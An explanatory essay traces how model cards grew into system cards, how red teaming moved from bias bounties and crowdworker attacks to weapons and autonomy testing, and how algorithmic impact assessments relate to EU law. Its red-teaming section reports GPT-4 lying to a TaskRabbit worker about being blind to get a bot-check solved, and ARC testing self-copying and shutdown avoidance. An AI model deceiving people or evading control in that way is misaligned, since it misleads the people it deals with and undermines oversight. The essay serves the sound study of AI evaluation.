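| Model details | Two versions of the model, when training ended and its main stages; nothing on size or architecture | Shrunk |
| Intended use | Mostly prohibited uses, such as high-risk government decisions and legal or health advice | Shrunk |
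| Factors | No list of relevant groups; a remark that the model works less well for speakers of some languages | Shrunk |
| Metrics | Mainly how likely the model is to produce content that breaks OpenAI's rules, and how well it avoids false statements | Replaced |
| Evaluation data | General descriptions, such as text that someone had flagged as untrue | Shrunk |
| Training data | A large set of text from the internet and other public, licensed and created sources | Shrunk |
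| Quantitative analyses | Comparisons between versions of the model, not between groups of people | Replaced |
| Ethical considerations | Twelve areas of risk, including bias, privacy, weapons and economic effects | Expanded |
| Caveats and recommendations | Warnings that the card is incomplete, and calls for better tests | Kept |
| No equivalent | Red teaming by outside experts | Added |
| No equivalent | Behaviour with and without safeguards | Added |
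| No equivalent | Usage policies, access controls and monitoring | Added |

The section on ethical considerations, which had been near the end of the model card, grew to fill most of the system card, while the sections on what the model was made of became much shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) doesn't supply the missing details. It states that the company trained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, but withholds the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. The safety argument has some force for details that would help others build a similar model, but it is harder to apply to a general description of whose writing the dataset contained.

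From the ethics researchers' point of view, the quantitative analyses lost the most. OpenAI reported that GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented details when working from a given text. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down averages like these. The system card also says that anyone using GPT-4 to help allocate jobs or resources needs to carefully evaluate its performance across different groups. OpenAI's own tests had concentrated on stereotypes and demeaning content, so it in effect left its customers to compare performance across groups.

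Xu and Mustafaraj found a similar pattern across OpenAI's documents. They examined nine reports and cards on GPT-1 to GPT-4, and successive versions of the company's usage policies. They assessed which of nine topics each document covered, and at which of three levels of detail. The company became clearer about its models' limits and permitted uses, but more secretive about how it made the models. It said little about the models' inner workings or evidence of their effects in the world, and its descriptions of safeguards lacked detail. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement and cover only one company, but they closely fit the contents of the GPT-4 card.

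By September 2026 the severe risks had also moved to the front. OpenAI's list of twelve areas for GPT-4 began with hallucinations (false or invented statements), harmful content and bias, and put weapons fifth and cybersecurity seventh, though the company said it didn't mean the list as a ranking. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 starts with weapons and covers bias later. A topic that seems to appear in both cards can also differ in meaning. Under "Acceleration", OpenAI had worried that releasing GPT-4 would make rival companies rush, while Anthropic now considers how far the model itself speeds up AI research.

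### Scorecards and longer cards

Anthropic adopted the name "system card" later than OpenAI, in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the content of its model cards had begun to change well before then. In July 2023 it published *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models*, which mainly covers Claude 2. That document combined a conventional model card, including uses to avoid, with tests for bias, truthfulness and dangerous behaviour.

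OpenAI made a more important change in August 2024, when it added a scorecard from its Preparedness Framework to the GPT-4o card. The scorecard rated the model's risk as medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Under the framework's rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. The GPT-4 card had described risks and safeguards, but there was no published threshold to compare them with. From GPT-4o onwards, readers could see which rule OpenAI had applied, although OpenAI had written the rule and assigned the ratings itself.

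The cards also grew longer, from one or two pages in the original proposal to 60 for GPT-4 and 232 for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of this growth is reasonable, because the newer systems have more uses to test and can act on their own. But even the main facts can be hard to find in a document that long.

### Missing and late cards in 2025

By 2025, many people expected major models to be released with a card, and they objected when two were not. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card until mid-April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when it made the model generally available. When the card appeared, critics complained that it contained too little information about safety tests.

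On April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. The following month OpenAI opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, and said it would publish test results for its models there and update them from time to time.

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a card exists to show that a new model has no new dangerous capabilities, since a model no more capable than its predecessors may not need a new assessment of that kind. But it doesn't work for the document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, which is for anyone deciding whether a model suits a particular task. Developers building products on GPT-4.1 needed to know its limits whether or not it was the most capable model of its time.

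Google's explanation is weaker because people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run into its faults, whatever Google called the release. If Google was reluctant to document a version it expected to change, it could have published a short card and updated it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019.

### Cards in late 2026

Extensive documentation is now common for leading models, though companies still use different names and formats for it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published system cards, while Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Google mainly used model cards, along with separate documents on the safety of its systems. The format described in Google's *Explore a model card* is close to the 2018 template, with sections on the model's inputs and outputs, training data,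 intended uses and limitations.

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The average for all 22 documents is under 22,000 words, so the ones that companies call model cards must be considerably shorter. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words according to the article's accompanying index, Free Systems' *Model Cards*. That is still below the average for system cards, mainly because Anthropic writes the longest ones.

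The index covers 28 models from nine developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Its makers chose which models to include, so it can't show how many models developers release without a card. Some developers were late to publish cards. Campsie and colleagues report that Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

Campsie and colleagues also found that the cards are hard to compare. Some companies concentrate on capability tests, and others on safety, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Many of the tests are a company's own. Even when two companies report the same test, they may have used different tools, questions or amounts of computing per answer, so a higher score may not mean a better model. Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing the most useful findings for each model into a summary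 the size of a trading card. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that readers could compare models using the developers' own cards, without someone else summarising them first.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, propose turning the system card into a running record of a system's security and safety problems. Each safety hazard would get its own identifier, as publicly known software flaws already do, so that users could check whether the developer had fixed it. They also want companies to publish the information in a form that software can read. Developers could update the record whenever the system changed, which would help with the problem that Meta identified in 2022. The record would cover only hazards that someone had found and reported.

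## How did red teaming come to test for catastrophic risks?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported on red teaming, which Mitchell and colleagues' model card had no section for. Red teaming came into AI from military planning and computer security, where the imagined enemy and its goal are usually clear. AI developers first used it mainly to look for offensive and biased output. From 2022 they also used it to test whether a model could help people with weapons and cyberattacks, or act dangerously on its own.

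The target affects who does the attacking, what counts as success and who sees the findings.

| | Military and computer security | Harmful output | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Staff or specialists imitating a particular enemy | Crowdworkers, volunteers, researchers or other language models | Experts in fields such as biology, chemistry, nuclear risks and cybersecurity |
| What counts as success | Defeating the plan, or breaking into the system | An offensive, biased or private reply | Real help towards severe harm, or a dangerous task the model completes alone |
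| What happens to the findings | They go to the owner, who fixes the weakness | Developers train models on them and sometimes publish them | Developers publish summaries and keep the details back |

### War games and computer networks

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites histories that trace the basic idea of red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for planners who played the Soviet Union while a "blue team" played the United States. People tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own plans, and a colleague ordered to think like the enemy has a reason to look for them.

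Computer security specialists adopted red teaming. A bank, for example, might ask a team to act like a criminal gang and try to get into its customers' records. Everyone can agree afterwards whether the team got in. The bank then fixes any weakness the team found, and has good reason not to publish the details, which would help real criminals.

Security specialists distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which experts try to find holes in a system. A red team starts from a particular adversary and works out which weaknesses that adversary would see. With a chatbot, it is much less clear who the adversary is, because a racist reply may go to a malicious user, a curious one or someone who asked an ordinary question.

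### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter used a bounty, a method from security, on a problem from AI ethics. It had been cropping photographs with a model that predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. Users complained in October 2020 that the model did not treat everyone equally, and Twitter's own study confirmed this. Twitter published the code in May 2021 and then offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms. A bounty involves the same kind of search for faults as red teaming, but anyone can enter and the organiser pays only for the best results.

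Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, thought of Twitter's algorithmic bias contest while attending the hacker conference DEF CON three years earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision* (2021). In its announcement, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), Twitter also named the security field as its inspiration. It ran the contest through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and announced the winners at DEF CON.

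Entrants had from July 30 to August 6 to examine the model. Twitter found it hard to decide how to score their entries, because bias has no equivalent of breaking into a system. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the scoring guide it created, which was based on earlier ways of assessing privacy and security risks. Different harms earned different numbers of points, and judges also considered how well entrants explained why a harm mattered.

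The winning entry changed faces in controlled ways and showed that the model was biased towards slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and that it picked out English script more often than Arabic in memes. Some of the successful entrants had no background in machine learning. Twitter published these results and said it would use the scoring guide in its own risk assessments.

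Twitter risked little by being so open, since it was already phasing out automatic cropping. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* pointed out that anyone could already have tested the cropping model by posting pictures from a dummy account. The models that choose which posts and advertisements people see would have been a more serious test. The five winners received only $7,000 in total. Even so, the contest found harms to groups that Twitter's own study had not covered, including older people and people with disabilities.

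### Crowdworkers against Anthropic's models

The next year, Anthropic published the results of a much larger exercise on language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to say harmful things. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks.

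Each worker wrote down a plan of attack and then talked with the model, usually for no more than four turns. At every turn the model produced two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement.

Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness, and then used the scores to make its chatbots safer. This differed from computer security, where a red team finds a flaw and somebody then fixes it, because the attacks themselves supplied data for the fix. That is one reason the company wanted so many attacks.

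The researchers compared four versions of the chatbot at three sizes. One version had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies preferred by people or by a model trained on people's choices. This version became harder to attack as it grew larger, according to the automatic harmlessness scores, while the others showed no such trend. But Anthropic had trained this version to do well on those scores, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Another version wrote 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful. It was generally the hardest to attack, though often because it avoided the question.

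People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement between them and the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, some of whom reused a template, such as asking for insulting terms for one group after another. The total of 38,961 attacks therefore overstates their variety.

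The reviewers also labelled each conversation by topic. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common, so this exercise at a frontier developer was largely about harms that AI ethics researchers studied.

Anthropic released the attacks to other researchers with a datasheet. Lovitt wrote it in the format that Gebru and colleagues had proposed, which starts with "motivation" and "composition" and asks who created the dataset and why. A frontier developer was now using both the name and the format in its red teaming work. There is also a personal link, since Ganguli and colleagues thank Gretchen Krueger, a lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, for comments on drafts.

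Some crowdworkers asked the models for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that neither they nor the workers could necessarily tell whether the answers would work. None of the attacks asked the models to write malicious code, although the training data included code. The researchers suggested asking outside organisations with specialist knowledge to test for these risks.

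### GPT-4 and the turn to weapons

OpenAI had already chosen outside researchers for their expertise to red-team DALL·E 2. For GPT-4, it recruited more than 50 experts, starting in August 2022, the month the model finished training. Their fields included fairness, misinformation, law and healthcare, as well as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, so the same exercise covered both stereotypes and weapons.

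OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of red teamers affected what they found. They typically had advanced degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its recruitment probably skewed the testing toward risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

The testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison matters because much of the relevant information is public, and a model that only repeats it adds little danger. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought the main risk was that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to someone without scientific training.

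However, the testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances, and many of its answers, especially the longer ones, were vague, impractical or wrong. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI noted that an attacker would also need materials and equipment. The testers assessed what the model could do and did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse it.

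The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with severe risks from AI, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power, make copies of itself and avoid being shut down. Earlier red teams had no reason to consider these abilities. ARC treated the model itself as a possible adversary, even without a malicious user.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and pass work to copies of itself. ARC then tested the model on tasks such as deceiving a particular person with a fake message, setting up another language model on a new server and hiring people online. In one trial, the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The model could produce a useful lie, but it failed at the larger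 task, and ARC judged it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

That conclusion applied only to the versions ARC had tested. ARC could not train the model further for the task, which might have improved its performance. It also had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and train it further for the task before anyone could reliably judge the released model. OpenAI released GPT-4 before this work was done.

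A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that the testers did not find one with the tools and time they had. This limitation matters less when a company is collecting offensive replies in order to train them away. It matters more when the company wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the company then hopes the attacks will fail, and failed attacks are the weaker evidence.

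### Why expertise and secrecy changed

A developer can pay members of the public to look for insults in a model's answers because most adults can recognise one, but few people can tell a workable method for making a weapon from a plausible but useless one. OpenAI found that GPT-4's wrong answers in this area often looked persuasive. An amateur tester might therefore report a useless answer as dangerous, or miss a dangerous one because it looked dull.

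Results from tests for catastrophic risks can also be more dangerous to publish. A collection of offensive conversations can upset readers and help someone train an offensive chatbot. Anthropic considered both dangers in 2022 but released its data, with possible personal information removed, because the data would also help others build safer models. Publishing working instructions for a weapon could do far more damage, including the harm the test was meant to prevent. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI blanked out the name of a chemical and used a harmless leukaemia drug to illustrate one risky use of the model.

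Feffer and colleagues found the same pattern in six exercises from 2022 and 2023. Developers or organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from three of them, and the full set of attacks from only one, Anthropic's crowdworker study. Anthropic did not publish specific findings from its later work on national security risks, and was instead trying out a way to report them privately to the parties concerned. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what expert teams cost.

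Keeping red-team findings private was in one respect a return to normal practice in computer security, where owners seldom publish their systems' weaknesses. But a bank's security team reports to the people who will suffer if the bank's systems fail, while many people at risk from a misused AI model have no connection with its developer and can't see the red team's report.

Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation. Ganguli and colleagues listed bad publicity among the arguments against releasing their data, and warned that most organisations have strong incentives not to share such findings. They expected this problem to worsen as models became more capable. When a developer withholds a result about weapons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public or itself, and often it may be doing both.

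### The public exercise at DEF CON

As the weapons tests became more secret, developers let more outsiders red-team their models for everyday harms. In August 2023, eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let people at DEF CON attack their language models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Chowdhury helped announce the exercise, two years after running Twitter's bounty at the same conference.

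Over two and a half days, 2,244 people working in 50-minute slots exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. They included 220 community college students and others from groups that, according to the organisers in Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, developers had traditionally left out of the early stages of new technology.

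The organisers set 21 challenges, sorted by the principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In some, participants tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, to say that one group of people was less valuable than another, or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. The credit card challenge received more than 2,000 submissions, and over 1,000 of them worked.

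Fixed challenges let the organisers count successes, but they also meant nobody was looking for faults the organisers hadn't thought of. Some participants said this was not really red teaming. The figures are hard to interpret as failure rates because people chose which challenges to attempt and could keep trying. The later report on the results came from Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, and had co-authors at Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes them as saying they did the analysis independently.

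A later DEF CON exercise combined red teaming with model cards. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that the organisers asked participants to find flaws in a language model that its model card had not captured. Brundage and colleagues had made a very similar proposal in 2020, to attach bounties to documentation. The card gave participants a specific claim to attack, much as a security team has a specific system to break into. The exercise also provided an outside check on the developer's account of the model, which model cards had mostly lacked.

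### GPT-4o and a division of labour

OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that they spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries, a much wider range than for GPT-4. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024, starting with 10 people who tested an early version with single exchanges and ending with 65 who used a near-final version through the phone app.

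The testers looked for new capabilities and tried to defeat the safeguards while OpenAI was building them. They examined areas including bias, private information, imitation of real people, users treating the model as a person, and the model's abilities in the natural sciences. Their reports then led OpenAI to build repeatable, scored tests. One test in the card measures whether the model properly handles requests to guess a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent, from their voice. An early version responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version did so 84% of the time.

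In this approach, red teamers explore a model until they find a problem, and the developer then turns that problem into a test it can run on every new version. Results from these tests are easier to compare over time than red teaming findings, but the tests cover only problems that someone has already found.

OpenAI assessed cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action separately, under the Preparedness Framework, the source of the card's risk ratings. The card also included outside assessments of dangerous capabilities. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI had described the work on weapons and autonomy as part of red teaming. By 2024 it had partly separated the evaluation of dangerous capabilities from red teaming, with separate thresholds, though the red teamers still included people with knowledge of chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

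### What can red teaming show?

By late 2023, red teaming had become part of government policy, and that year's US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. Critics objected that the term had no settled meaning. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues reported that almost every conversation among experts at DEF CON had turned to what AI red teaming included and how to do it.

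They argued that red teaming works best when people agree beforehand on what counts as a flaw, such as a leaked credit card number. It works badly for fairness, because people may disagree about whether a troubling reply the red team produced was unfair. It also reveals little about harms that arise when an organisation uses a model on real people, for example to decide who gets a benefit. They recommended using it alongside impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation, and warned against treating it as a "seal of approval".

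Weapons tests don't clearly meet those conditions either. Nobody disputes that helping someone build a biological weapon would be harmful, but a model can give more or less help. OpenAI found that GPT-4 saved testers several hours. Whether that is a lot depends on how long the whole project would take and which other obstacles remain. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had not published a threshold for how much help was too much.

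Feffer and colleagues also found that the exercises they studied were very hard to compare, because they differed in their goals, their teams, the time and access that testers had, and what the organisers reported. Time limits especially affected crowdworkers, who tended to return to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get and leave harder ones untested. Automated attackers also missed some harms, because the programs that scored their attacks had been trained on existing collections of offensive conversations.

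They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to presenting it publicly as an answer to every risk. They thought this came close to "security theater", a display that reassures regulators without giving them a concrete solution. They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer, covering the version under test, the adversary in mind, the team's resources and who would see the report. Like a datasheet, the list relies on the people who did the work to describe it honestly.

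Developers mostly agreed about the limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that the definition of AI red teaming lacked clarity. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI called red teaming one method among several and "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It also planned to adopt clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurance. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges open questions about how to do red teaming and scepticism about whether it is effective, but defends it as a way to imitate real attacks on a complete product, which standard tests of a model can't do.

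This is a fair defence of red teaming as exploration. It is less convincing when a company presents the number of testers and languages as a measure of safety, because those figures describe effort. To judge safety, a reader would also need to know what the testers tried, how long they had and which serious problems remained. In tests involving weapons, the developer may have good reasons to withhold those details.

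Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may hear less about possible weaknesses. A team may come under pressure to find less if it expects its findings to be published or to delay a product. System cards encourage people to confuse the two practices by presenting red-teaming results alongside the reasons for release.

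### What ethics researchers added

AI researchers, including some who worked on ethics, borrowed red teaming from security. Chowdhury got the idea for a bias bounty from a hacker conference. A year before her contest, Brundage and colleagues had based their recommendation on practice in computer security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) claims that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity.

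Ethics researchers helped widen what counted as a flaw and who could look for one. Twitter's contest treated a preference for lighter skin as a flaw to find and report, like a security hole, and the DEF CON exercise looked for similar flaws in some of the most capable models of the time. Language researchers also contributed, having paid crowdworkers to provoke offensive replies before Anthropic did. By 2023 US policy had adopted the wider meaning. The executive order's definition of AI red teaming listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to find, together with misuse and unforeseen behaviour.

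## Are frontier risk assessments descended from algorithmic impact assessments?

Red teaming can reveal faults in an AI system, but somebody still has to decide whether to use it. Researchers proposed algorithmic impact assessments so that public bodies would make that decision openly and give the people affected a say. Developers of frontier models now also assess risks before release, and EU law requires it for the most capable models. The two procedures have much in common, but most of it is standard practice in older industries, and frontier assessments lack the features that made the original proposal distinctive.

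### AI Now's proposal

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) set out the AI Now Institute's plan for American public agencies. Police forces, courts and schools were already using software to predict crime, assess defendants and rate teachers, and the public often learned about it only from journalists or researchers. In New Orleans, Palantir had given the police its data analysis software for free, so the city council was less likely to notice than if the police had bought it. After reporters revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

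Suppose a city's benefits office wants software that picks out claims for fraud checks. Under the proposal, the office would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system", so that people could object if it was too narrow. A definition that covered spell-checkers would be too broad. The office would then describe the software's purpose, reach and timetable, and assess it for errors, bias and harm to particular communities. It would also explain how outside researchers could examine the software once it was running. The office would do all this before committing to the software.

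The public could then comment. If the office had overlooked a serious problem, or had let the vendor withhold too much as trade secrets, people could complain to an oversight body or go to court. Reisman and colleagues wanted these challenges to be able to stop a harmful system. The office would also repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

Reisman and colleagues took the idea of algorithmic impact assessments directly from older kinds of impact assessment, and used environmental law as their main example. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies have to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". Reisman and colleagues accepted that these evaluations had not ended environmental damage, but pointed to research crediting them with making agencies take the environment more seriously. EU data protection law also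 required assessments for risky uses of personal data, but organisations did not have to publish them or let outside researchers check them.

Others had made similar suggestions for algorithms. In 2016, a group of fairness researchers drew up questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch. In 2017, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for police software.

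The environmental model has a serious weakness. An agency must study the damage a project would do, but judges will not overrule it for going ahead anyway, because the US Supreme Court decided in 1980 that the environmental law only lays down a procedure (Selbst, 2021, *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*).

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, in the form of a scored questionnaire, before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to manage the risk. The table shows the maximum score in each risk area, with invented scores for a system that checks benefits claims.

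| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the benefits system at Level III (51% to 75%). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, and Level IV (very high impact) covers scores above 75%.

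A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points, meaning 62 or more, deducts 15% from its raw score. With 62 points, the benefits system's score falls from 95 to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum raw score, and the system drops from Level III to Level II. It would stay at Level III with 61 points. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level.

That single point matters because the level determines the department's duties. Under the 2023 version of the secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person has to make the final decision at Level III, and the department head has to approve the system. Neither is required at Level II. Both levels require peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Some duties may have changed since, because the secretariat drew up amendments in *Text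 changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final result. In one result published by the Government of Canada, a system that helps staff prioritise active claims had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review or tell clients about the system.

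Some of the scoring rules are odd. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk makes a system look safer. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department could score nothing for it and still earn the full deduction.

The directive also gives people a narrower right than Reisman and colleagues wanted. Departments have to tell clients how to challenge a decision about their own case, whereas AI Now's plan would have let the public challenge the decision to adopt the system.

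### Complying without changing anything

Selbst thought the two purposes of impact assessments were to make developers consider harms early and to produce records that regulators could learn from. He thought assessments with open-ended questions suited these purposes better than Canada's questionnaire did. But his main concern was what would happen if a law required private companies to assess themselves.

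He based his prediction on the work of Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up diversity offices and training programmes. Judges came to treat these as evidence that a company was obeying the law, even where the workplace was no more equal than before. Managers also preferred talking about diversity, which they could present as good for business, to talking about discrimination.

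Selbst expected something similar with algorithms. A law on impact assessments has to leave companies some discretion because their engineers know the systems best, and companies can use that discretion to decide what the law means in practice. A company might produce a thorough-looking assessment that deals mostly with lawsuits and bad publicity, then release the product as planned. This can happen without bad faith, because most of the staff are there to build products that make money and tend to see social harm as one more business risk.

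Selbst proposed that legislators set clear minimum outcomes as well as a procedure. He still supported impact assessments, since even incomplete records could help regulators write better rules later. Canada's experience suggests that getting organisations to do the assessment can also be difficult. Selbst cited a 2021 press report that the country's defence department had skirted federal AI rules.

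Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguished the harms people suffer from the impacts assessors record. An environmental assessment might estimate how much a factory will pollute a river, but it doesn't directly measure the harm, which is that people downstream fall ill.

An impact is therefore a proxy for a harm, sometimes a poor one, and whoever chooses the measure also decides which harms count. For the benefits system, a department might compare how often the software wrongly flags people from different groups. That would be useful, but it wouldn't measure the harm to a family that can't pay the rent while it waits for an appeal.

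Metcalf and colleagues' most striking example is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 about its role in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of helping to spread hatred against the Rohingya minority. The consultants followed international guidelines and found that Facebook had affected rights such as security and privacy. They noted that the company might fail to remove accounts used to incite violence. But the report did not mention the refugee crisis, in which about 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. It mentioned genocide only twice, once in connection with steps Facebook had taken and once with help the company could offer victims.

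Metcalf and colleagues also argued that an organisation is accountable only if it must answer to a "forum", such as a regulator or a court, that can judge its account and demand changes. Facebook chose which findings to act on, so it was in effect its own forum. They thought a scored yes-or-no questionnaire like Canada's was also a shallow form of accountability, because it did not require departments to explain how a system worked. They accepted that assessors need measures of some kind, but wanted affected communities to help choose them.

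### Three assessments in EU law

The EU now requires three kinds of assessment that resemble algorithmic impact assessments: one for online platforms, one for certain users of AI and one for developers of the most capable models.

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before adding features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law lists illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and gender-based violence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the first published round, in late 2024, when nineteen services released risk assessments and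 audit reports. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered this an important step towards accountability.

A board of European regulators must publish an annual overview of these risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, criticised the board's first overview as largely a descriptive compilation. Platforms now have to explain themselves to regulators, as Metcalf and colleagues wanted, but that achieves little if the regulators only summarise what they receive.

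Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is the closest of the three to AI Now's proposal. It requires public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. They must describe who the system will affect, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then report the results to a regulator, rather than to the public as AI Now proposed.

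Article 55 of the same Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model. Developers must test these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. "Systemic risk" here means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. This differs from its meaning in the Digital Services Act, though it still includes harm to fundamental rights.

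### The steps in the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on how to assess a risk. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. Developers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

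CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a risk management process with four main steps that developers go through before major decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an old one.

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer also has to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
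2. The developer analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
3. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. These include the companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should not go ahead with the release until every risk is acceptable.

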